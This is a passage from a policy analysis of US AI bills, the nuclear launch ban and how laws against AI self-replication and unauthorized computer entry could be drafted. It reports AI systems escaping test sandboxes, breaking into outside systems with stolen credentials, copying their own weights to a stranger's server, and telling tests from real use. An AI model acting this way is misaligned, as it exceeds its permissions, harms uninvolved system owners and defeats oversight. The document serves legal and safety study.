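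The coding agent's copying would very likely meet several of the alternatives, since nobody asked for it and it went beyond repairing a billing program. Even so, the company would not have broken the law that night. It would not have to volunteer a report of the copying either, because S. 2938 requires developers to supply information only on request. Under the bill, the department reports to developers and to Congress.

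Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a recommendation for permanent federal oversight. It would analyze test results on self-replication, scheming, weaponization and other behavior, and propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by its ability to match or exceed people across most domains. The department could suggest that the government take over the industry, but it could not order a model off the market.

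The sponsors chose to gather evidence first and write rules later. One of the bill's stated purposes is to ensure that regulatory decisions rest on "empirical testing". That is a reasonable answer to Amodei's warning about immature tests, but it is slow, because Congress would have had to pass another law after receiving the recommendations. If Congress had enacted the bill on the day Hawley introduced it, the recommendations would have been due in late September 2026, two months after House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

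The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will expire at the end of the current Congress unless it is enacted first.

### An outside group's stronger bill

On April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, published a more forceful draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. *Model Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) lists the draft's main elements as permits for advanced AI, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The group invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text.

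The clearest difference is the emergency powers, which appear neither in the five parts of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework nor in any of the three Senate bills. The draft's critics feared that officials could hold such powers for too long. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, rejected one critic's figure of six months. He wrote that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, and called this "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies".

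Even this draft relied more on permits and official discretion than on a list of forbidden behaviors. An emergency power is closer to a shutdown order than to Russell's recall, because an official decides whether to use it.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft, and a year later the Center for AI Policy was still looking for a sponsor. Its *Model Legislation* index lists a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which the group published in late April 2025 and described as establishing "critical testing requirements". Over roughly the same period, Hawley and Blumenthal moved from proposing licensing to proposing testing.

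### Four proposals, none triggered by behavior

| | Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | S. 3312 (November 2023, amended 2024) | S. 5616 (December 2024) | S. 2938 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the law | Sophisticated general-purpose ability, or a high-risk use | Use in sensitive decisions, such as those about infrastructure, policing or jobs | Training above 10^26 operations, with broad ability or a design for certain risky fields, and availability in the US | Training above 10^26 operations |
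| What the company must do | Register, obtain a license, test, disclose failures | Report on risks; for critical-impact systems, also certify compliance with standards | Follow safety and security standards, evaluate the model, notify the government before release | Join the testing program and supply what it requests |
| Penalty | Enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits | Up to $300,000 or twice the product's value, whichever is greater | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |
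| Can an official stop deployment? | Yes, by refusing a license | Only after an intentional violation | Yes, over five named risks | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| Can an official withdraw a released system? | Not among the five parts | No express power, but can order "remedial action" | No express power | No express power |
| What happened | No bill with a licensing system from the two senators | Committee approval, then expired | Expired without a vote | In committee as of June 2026 |

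As the first row of the table shows, two of the bills use training size to decide what they cover, S. 3312 uses the system's purpose, and the framework combines general ability with purpose. Russell's red lines applied regardless of a system's size or purpose. A small model that broke into a bank's computers without being told to would fall outside both size-based bills, and outside S. 3312 too unless someone was using it for one of the listed decisions.

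The strongest controls also apply around the time of release. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both define deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". A model that escaped during internal work would not meet that definition. S. 2938 could still apply to its developer through the testing program, but neither bill makes the escape itself a violation. Bengio's demand for proof of safety before full training would have covered the period before release.

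S. 3312 could probably have included a red line most easily. The commerce secretary would have written its standards in "objective terms", and might have been able to write one that barred a system running a power grid from copying itself. A violation would have triggered an order to fix the problem. But the standards were meant for testing and evaluation, so a company could have challenged such a rule in court, and the rule would have covered only the listed uses.

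Neither chamber voted on any of the four bills, so the table is better evidence of what sponsors thought worth proposing than of what Congress would accept. The sponsors mostly chose procedural duties, sometimes with a veto before release. S. 3312, which expressly bars the secretary from blocking a release because of the findings in a risk report, was the only bill to win a committee vote. That may reflect timing as much as preference, since Romney introduced his bill two weeks before the Congress ended. Lawmakers were willing to write a flat prohibition in one area, autonomous nuclear launch, where the ban would apply to the government's own use of AI.

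## How far did the ban on autonomous nuclear launch get, and why that one?

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act on May 1, 2023. Twelve weeks later, Russell asked the Senate to forbid algorithms that can decide to kill, so the bill cannot have come from his testimony. Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, sought the same ban that year, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Lieu later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act.

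Congress has not enacted the ban, but it did enact a weaker statement of policy in December 2024. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved an outright prohibition as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress was still negotiating in late November.

### What the 2023 bill would have forbidden

The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (S. 1394) states its prohibition in one sentence. It would bar federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapons system not subject to "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets" for a launch.

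The bill would bar funding, a common way for Congress to control the military. The bar would apply in "any fiscal year", so it would not need annual renewal. The bill contains no penalty of its own, but an older law, the Antideficiency Act, penalizes federal officials who spend money that Congress has not made available. The bar covers only the use of an autonomous launch system to choose targets or fire, so the Pentagon could still pay to design and build one.

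S. 1394 takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. The definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The bill would use the version of the directive in force on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later loosen the statute by rewriting its policy.

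This definition leaves out AI that only gives advice. Suppose a warning system misreads radar data and reports an incoming attack, and the president orders a launch a few minutes later. The system did not select or engage any target, so the spending bar would not apply. The bill also includes a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI should not make "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". That statement would not cover this example either, because the president made the decision.

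The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. An officer who could only approve or reject a strike that a machine had planned would probably not meet this definition. But the bill does not define "control", so it is unclear whether an officer with two minutes to check a computer's target list controls the selection.

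The clause on targets matters because it applies before anyone gives a launch order. Without it, the military could let an autonomous system choose what to hit and satisfy the law by having a person carry out the launch.

All of this binds the government, so a company that sold the Pentagon an AI model would not violate S. 1394, whatever the model did. The bill bans a use of AI, while a behavioral red line bans something the system itself does. To take a far-fetched example, suppose officers install an AI system to schedule maintenance at a missile base, and it sends a launch command that nobody wanted. They used the system to schedule maintenance, not "to launch a nuclear weapon", so it is doubtful that anyone spent money illegally. Under a behavioral red line, the unauthorized command would be the violation.

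### A policy that already existed

The principle predates Markey's bill. The bill's findings quote the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. The commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

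The findings also quote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. In it, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In a February 2023 declaration on military AI, the State Department asked other countries to do much the same.

S. 1394 is narrower than the policy behind it in one respect. The policy's call for a human in the loop for "informing" decisions would cover the faulty radar warning, at least in principle, but the bill's spending bar would not. The bill would have made the rule more durable, though, because only Congress can repeal a statute, while a president can replace a posture review at any time.

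### From a spending bar to a statement of policy

The Senate sent S. 1394 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Markey introduced it, and ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Markey had meanwhile tried to attach a different text to the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2025. The Congressional Record (2024) prints his amendment of July 23, 2024, which he filed with Sanders, Warren and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The amendment would have declared it "the policy of the United States" to keep a human in the loop, in words taken almost entirely from the posture review. Unlike the 2023 bill, it covered "informing" the president's decisions, but it dropped that bill's spending bar, clause on targets and definition of human control. Markey presumably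 thought a restatement of existing policy would be easier to attach. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means it was on file for a senator to call up and does not imply that anyone had debated it.

The final defense act did include language on AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces. One part is a sense of Congress that AI could improve early warning, planning and the modeling of weapons, provided that it does not put strategic assets at greater risk. The other, labeled a "statement of policy", declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

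Section 1638 is law, but it declares what "should not" happen without prohibiting it. It does not withhold money, create an offense or define what counts as a positive human action. It protects human action at a late stage, when the military carries out a decision the president has already made, and does not require a person to choose the targets.

Some descriptions of section 1638 overstate what it does. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped develop the provision, claims the measure ensures that final authorization stays with humans. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* correctly calls it a statement of policy, but says it directs that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control". That phrase comes from the 2023 debate and does not appear in the section.

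The section still has some value because members of Congress can cite it when they question officials, and a new administration cannot delete it by publishing a new posture review. It also matched American diplomacy. Nextgov/FCW's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on a similar policy in Lima that November.

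The Institute for Law & AI picked out five notable AI provisions in the following year's act, for fiscal 2026. One concerned a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none was specifically about nuclear launch.

### The prohibition returns in 2026

Congress became more interested in 2026, largely because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March, as Liang recounts.

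On March 17, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4113. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The ban is a direct prohibition rather than a spending bar, has no exception for systems under human control, and applies to AI in general, not only to autonomous weapons. Read literally, it might keep AI out of any part of the launch process, even when a person has given the order, though "execution" probably does not cover choosing targets or advising the president.

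Slotkin's bill would also bar the department from using AI to track or profile people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and from letting autonomous weapons use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defense secretary could waive only the limit on lethal force. Each waiver would last up to a year and could be renewed. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely than trained human operators to act against the commander's intent. The secretary could not waive the ban on autonomous nuclear launch, however low the system's error rate.

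Other proposals followed in June. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) describes a bill from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. It had no cosponsors, and Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill. Her bill would have banned AI from nuclear targeting, which Markey's had sought to do only for systems without meaningful human control. Adam Schiff of California introduced a separate proposal, and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

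The version that advanced came from Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for defense policy and defense spending. They introduced it on June 8. The Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted it into the base text of the committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill, along with much of the Kelly-Subramanyam proposal, and the committee finished its markup on June 10. According to Liang, the bill would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting.

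Slotkin had expected her own language to go into the base text. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. By that standard, the Republicans who controlled the committee had agreed to the launch ban, three years after Markey's bill stalled in the same committee when Democrats controlled it.

| Text | Legal force | Launch | Choice of targets | Information behind the decision |
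|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1394 (2023) | Would bar spending | Covered, unless humans keep meaningful control | Covered on the same terms | Not covered |
| Markey amendment (2024) | Would state a policy | Covered | Not named | Covered |
| Section 1638 (enacted 2024) | States a policy | Covers human action to carry out the president's decision | Not named | Not named |
| S. 4113 (2026) | Would prohibit | Covers execution | Not named | Not named |
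| Senate defense bill (2026) | Would prohibit | Covers the decision | Not covered | Unclear |

The last cell is uncertain because using AI "for" a decision can mean more than one thing. A ban on letting AI make the decision would allow the faulty radar system, while a ban on using AI to help make it might not.

### Looser rules for other weapons

The committee set much looser limits on conventional autonomous weapons. Its bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over them, a standard that Directive 3000.09 already contains but has never clearly defined. The weapons would have to allow human supervision, intervention and shutdown, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would test them against adversaries that adapt and keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

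Some of this resembles Russell's kill switch, but commanders decide whether to use it. Unintended behavior leads to a database entry, not the weapon's withdrawal. As Liang notes, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Where the defense bill stands

The House bill is weaker than the Senate's because it lets the Pentagon decide more of what its directive on autonomous systems and military AI says. It would require the department to update the directive, taking into account many of the issues in the Senate bill. The House passed it 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*.

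In the Senate, a motion to begin debate on the committee's bill failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Here too the reasons had little to do with AI. MeriTalk reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall funding level.

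Negotiators then had to write a compromise text. Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, reported that talks were still under way on November 28. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had called the bill's future uncertain because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers and the parties disagreed over spending and Iran. The launch ban could survive the talks, be weakened to another statement of policy, or expire with the whole bill on January 3, 2027. Expiry would probably delay the ban rather than end it, since Democrats wrote most of the 2026 proposals and will control the committees next year.

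### Why this line was easy to draft

Only the US government can launch an American nuclear weapon, so the ban doesn't need a computing threshold, a revenue cutoff or a definition of "developer" to specify whom it covers. A launch is also a single, recognizable act, unlike the broad "loss-of-control scenario" in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill.

The rule is harder to write for steps further from the launch itself. The military chooses targets partly in war plans it draws up long before a crisis. "Informing" a decision could include satellite images, weather forecasts and intelligence summaries, many of which already pass through software. This may be why the committee's text concentrates on the decision to launch.

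Existing policy also helped, because the ban did not require the Pentagon to give up anything it was doing. China's agreement in Lima weakened the argument that a ban would leave the United States at a disadvantage. No company makes money from autonomous nuclear launch, so none had a commercial reason to oppose the ban.

The 2026 bills are good evidence that this last difference matters, because in each bill the same lawmakers were regulating the same department and still treated nuclear launch more strictly than other autonomous weapons. Slotkin's bill allowed waivers for autonomous weapons but not for nuclear launch. The Senate committee wrote a flat ban on autonomous nuclear launch and a flexible standard for autonomous weapons. The military wants conventional autonomous weapons and companies want to sell them, while almost nobody is asking for an AI that can start a nuclear war.

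### Does the ban change anything?

One objection is that a law against something nobody plans to do changes little. The Pentagon made a version of this argument about Slotkin's bill in March 2026. According to Newswav, it insisted that it already complied with the limits she wanted, and Sean Parnell, a Defense Department official, said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

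Slotkin replied that good intentions are not law. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she told Pentagon nominees at a hearing, and she blamed both parties in Congress for the lack. The 2023 sponsors had made the case more mildly in their findings, quoting the commission's advice to affirm existing policy "clearly and publicly".

Events in 2026 mostly support Slotkin. On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the source of both the "human judgment" standard and S. 1394's definition of an autonomous weapon. The memorandum shows how easily an administration can reopen rules that exist only as policy, though nothing suggests that Trump wants AI to launch nuclear weapons. Hegseth's order also makes a statute more important in practice. If suppliers must accept "any lawful use", their contracts no longer add limits,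 and only the law and whatever policies the Pentagon chooses to keep restrict the military's use of AI.

The objection is stronger against the narrower versions of the ban. AI seems more likely to contribute to a nuclear war by misleading a president who has only minutes to decide, through a mistaken warning or a badly chosen list of options, than by firing without orders. Markey's 2024 amendment covered the case of a misled president, but only as a statement of policy, and neither S. 1394 nor Slotkin's bill clearly covers it.

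## Can a ban on self-replication or computer break-ins be written so that a court can apply it?

A ban on autonomous nuclear launch only has to bind one government. A ban on self-replication would have to bind thousands of companies and hobbyists, and copying software is one of the most ordinary things computers do. A drafter could probably still write a ban that a court could apply, but it would need more words than the red lines in testimony and open letters usually have. Here is a one-sentence version, which is only an illustration and comes from no bill:

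> *Illustration:* No AI system may copy itself to another computer without authorization.

### Four kinds of copying

When a cloud service gets busy, software automatically starts extra copies of the model on more machines, without anyone approving each one. If "authorization" means a separate decision for each copy, the sample ban makes ordinary cloud computing illegal. The 2024 Beijing statement, which would require a human to explicitly approve and help, has the same problem if a court applies it to each copy. The ban should therefore accept advance approval under a written policy that limits how many copies may run and where. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, also favors advance policies, because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case. Under the proposal, software would check every replication against the policy before allowing it,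 and would not pass on the actions of an unregistered copy.

An agent with a large job often starts several sub-agents, which are usually further sessions of the same model. Starting them does not copy the model's weights, and the company's servers handle the extra requests. A self-replication ban that covers only the copying of weights would therefore allow sub-agents. It would also allow an agent to copy its instructions and control software to a stranger's machine while still calling the company's model over the internet. This gap seems tolerable, because the company could cut off that copy's access to the model.

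The ban is meant for cases like the coding agent that copied its weights to a stranger's server, but under the sample wording the company's lawyers could argue that the stranger welcomed the file or that the customer told the agent to do whatever the job required. To rule out both arguments, the ban should require permission from someone entitled to authorize copying the weights and from someone entitled to authorize putting them on the receiving computer. Both permissions should have to come from humans. Otherwise an agent with a company payment card could rent a server in the company's name and, in effect, authorize its own copy. The ban should also cover attempts, as Russell proposed in 2024.

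A student who downloads an open-weight model has copied it, but the model did nothing, so the words "copy itself" already exclude the download. They are less clear if the student asks the model, running as an agent, to install itself on a second laptop. If the developer's license allows copying and the student owns the laptop, there is permission for both. Suppose the student instead lets the model spread to strangers' computers. Someone should be liable, but it makes little sense to choose a developer that published the weights months ago and cannot see what people do with them. The ban should apply to the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the system. With those changes it might read:

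> *Illustration, revised:* An operator violates this section if its AI system copies or attempts to copy its own model weights to another computer, unless humans entitled to control the weights and that computer have approved the copying in advance, either case by case or under a written policy.

This permits the cloud copies, the sub-agents and the second laptop, and it forbids the copy on the stranger's server. A real statute would also have to cover slightly altered weights, or changing a few numbers in the file would defeat it. It would also have to specify who is responsible for an escaped copy's later conduct, since nobody is deliberately operating it. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the person or company responsible for the original agent should be liable for anything an unregistered copy does.

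### Whose permission makes a break-in legal?

Break-ins are easier to define because courts have decades of experience with them, but a one-line ban can still be unclear. A hypothetical ban that reads "No AI system may enter a computer without authorization" doesn't specify whose authorization is needed. Companies often pay security specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and a specialist can use an AI agent for the job. The attack is legal because the target's owner agreed to it. The ban should therefore require permission from that owner, not just from the company running the agent.

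In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but Hugging Face had not consented to the break-in.

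Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during security tests. Some of the prompts described the environment as a simulation, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), although a configuration error had given the models access to the real internet. A rule based on the models' instructions might excuse those break-ins, but one based on the consent of the systems' owners would not.

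An agent that exceeds its assignment is harder to classify. Suppose a client hires a firm to test its web server, and the firm's agent also opens the client's payroll database. That looks like a break-in, because the client agreed only to the web server test. If the coding agent rewrites a second program that nobody mentioned, it has also exceeded its assignment, but it has not broken into anything.

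The Supreme Court has given a workable description of "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as files, folders or databases. The Ninth Circuit quotes it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). A ban could cover entry into any part of a computer that the owner has closed to the agent. It should also cover using someone else's password, because OpenAI's models used stolen credentials, as Lawfare reported.

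Without this distinction, the ban would also cover a lot of harmless conduct. The blogger Seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, describes results from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, captured 210 targets but got credit for only 120, because it reached the other 90 through a weakness other than the assigned one. A rule against exceeding an assignment would count 90 violations. A rule based on the owner's permission would presumably count none, since the researchers had set up the targets for models to attack. The revised ban might read:

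The revised illustration reads, "An operator violates this section if its AI system enters, or attempts to enter, a computer or a closed part of one without the owner's permission."

This wording does not mention what anyone intended, which is its biggest departure from existing law.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act reaches

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which Congress passed in 1984 and later expanded. One of its broadest provisions punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. The law covers any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, which includes nearly every machine on the internet. A victim can also sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

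The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not make self-replication an offense. If the coding agent sent its weights to a server whose owner welcomed them, it did not enter that server without permission. The CFAA might still cover the agent's use of a password to get into the company's storage, but the victim would then be the company, not the server's owner.

A leading case on intent involves a self-replicating program. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a "worm", a program that travels from computer to computer, to demonstrate the weakness of network security. He wanted it to spread without attracting attention, so the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines with a false "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got that answer. He underestimated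 how often the worm would check the same machines. Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the provision then in force required them to prove that he intended to access computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage. He had built a worm to enter machines where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, so the court upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

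Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody has charged OpenAI, pointing out that the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. The important difference is what the humans intended. Morris meant his program to enter strangers' computers and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI's staff, by the company's account, meant their models to hack inside a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the open internet except for one link. The most obvious accusation against OpenAI is carelessness, and the *Morris* opinion helps the company there because it quotes a Senate report explaining that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

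Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that prosecutors might be able to use a CFAA provision on recklessly causing damage against a company that deliberately disables safety guardrails while leaving a connection to outside networks. Their theory has some factual support because, according to Seldo, OpenAI staff co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, which had warned in May that agents look for targets beyond the assigned ones. But the provision also requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, so it doesn't solve the main problem.

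Prosecutors probably can't rely on the model's own intent either. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a dispute over Perplexity's AI agent, which shops on Amazon for users. The court reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On those facts, it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

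The ruling came at a preliminary stage, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court confined its holding to the facts presented. The case involved an agent that did what its user asked. If an agent breaks in unasked, there may be no person who intentionally used it to enter. The Ninth Circuit also repeated that courts should resolve ambiguities in the CFAA against the government, which makes a prosecution based on a novel reading of the statute riskier.

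The CFAA therefore covers a person who tells an agent to break into a computer or releases a program built to do so, but probably not a company whose agent breaks in unexpectedly. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had filed no charges over the OpenAI breach by mid-October, and that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the act to "AI agent operators". American drafters have little foreign law to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI, and found none on offensive cyber capabilities.

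### What can a test prove?

A court can establish after the fact that a model copied itself. Russell also wanted developers to prove before release that it would not, which is much harder because tests are better at revealing a model's capabilities than at ruling out future behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers skills a model would need to replicate across the internet, including obtaining computing power, copying itself onto the new machines and keeping its access to them. On 11 tasks involving such skills, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60 percent. The tasks were simplified and took place in controlled settings, and the leading models were better at getting money and computing power than at the later steps. The institute thought real-world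 success was unlikely at that point and had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

According to the institute, a model that cannot do the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to put the steps together.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that several models broke into a vulnerable server and copied themselves there, and that the copies then did the same to new targets. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested a narrower skill, writing code that lets a model replicate. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. None of the smaller models that the researchers ran locally succeeded. In both papers, the researchers asked for the behavior, so neither shows how often a model would do it unprompted.

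Measuring how often a model misbehaves unprompted would require a very large number of tests. The institute checked more than 2,700 transcripts for a different behavior, deliberate underperformance on tests, and found no cases. Even if its detector missed nothing and the runs were independent, that result would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 900. If the same number of runs turned up no self-copying, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and a popular model may handle millions of requests a day.

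This arithmetic also holds only if models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some models can now tell tests from ordinary use and change their behavior accordingly. Since tests cannot prove that a model will never cross a red line, legislators would have to accept an estimated risk, strong containment, or both.

Today's models would fare very differently under a capability threshold than under a behavioral red line. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It would probably cross a threshold on hacking ability, but it broke no red line, because the testers had built the simulation for it to attack.

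| Event | Threshold on the ability to hack or replicate | Red line on doing so without permission |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a simulated network attack | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| A model copies itself between test machines at researchers' request | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| An open-weight model with the same ability sits unused on a laptop | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
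| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Probably crossed before the break-in | Crossed |
| A weaker model passes every test, then copies itself to a stranger's server | Perhaps missed by the tests | Crossed |

A strict threshold on replication could apply even to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, whereas a red line would apply only once one of those models had copied itself.

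### Objections to banning the behavior

Critics often say red lines are too vague. Under the Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, found researchers divided over red lines, and even supporters expected trouble defining them. One participant said that the more concrete a line gets, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. But the interviews were about AI automating its own research, and "self-improvement" is a much vaguer idea than copying a file to a server without permission.

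The revised bans still leave some cases unclear, but so does the CFAA. The *Morris* court accepted that some future case might fall in a "nebulous area" between unauthorized access and exceeding authorized access, but found that Morris's conduct was well outside it. A court could treat the coding agent the same way. Vagueness looks like a strong objection to a ban on "loss of control" but a fairly weak one to a ban on specific acts.

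*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) raises a different objection to narrow rules, arguing that people who write red lines case by case can never list every danger and tend to add new ones only after something has gone wrong. It proposes instead to define red lines by the patterns of reasoning that produce dangerous outputs. That might help developers monitor their models, but a court would find a model's reasoning much harder to judge than a record of where its weights went. Russell never claimed that his list was complete, and an incomplete list can still be useful, just as a law against burglary is useful even though it does not prevent fraud.

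The liability objection is more serious. The revised bans impose strict liability, meaning they punish an operator even if it took every reasonable precaution. As a guide from Just Security explains, most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. A company that learns of the copying four days later did not know about it at the time. Sending its engineers to prison would be unfair, and might not make anyone more careful.

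Strict civil liability is easier to defend. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI companies to keepers of wild animals, who are liable for the harm their animals do however careful they were. Someone suing for negligence would have to prove what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model. That would be hard because even the developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

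Courts could also hold companies liable for AI systems as employers are for employees, but this would leave a serious gap. Weil points out that a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under the same rule, a company would be liable for a model that cheated on its assigned task, as OpenAI's did, but probably not for one that pursued a goal of its own. Strict liability would cover the second case, which people worried about loss of control fear most.

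A statute could impose civil penalties on the operator without proof of fault and reserve criminal penalties for people who acted knowingly or recklessly. The civil penalties would still be hard on small operators. A student whose downloaded model unexpectedly spread could face the same rule as OpenAI, so the penalty should probably depend on the operator's resources and on the harm.

The last objection is that a ban would discourage safety testing. If an attempt to replicate is a violation, a company breaks the law each time it provokes one to study it, and a company that never tests appears to comply. Legislators can exempt tests, as the AI Kill Switch Act does in its definition of loss of control, but the July breaches began in tests. So the exemption would have to cover only attempts against machines set up for the test, and the company would have to be liable once the system reached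 anyone else's computer.

Even with a careful exemption, companies would have a reason not to look for leaks. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing its own transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to Cohen and colleagues. If a large automatic penalty had been in place, Anthropic's lawyers might well have advised against the review. Lower penalties for companies that promptly report their own violations and large penalties for concealment would each reduce the problem.

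## How would a mandatory recall of an AI model work?

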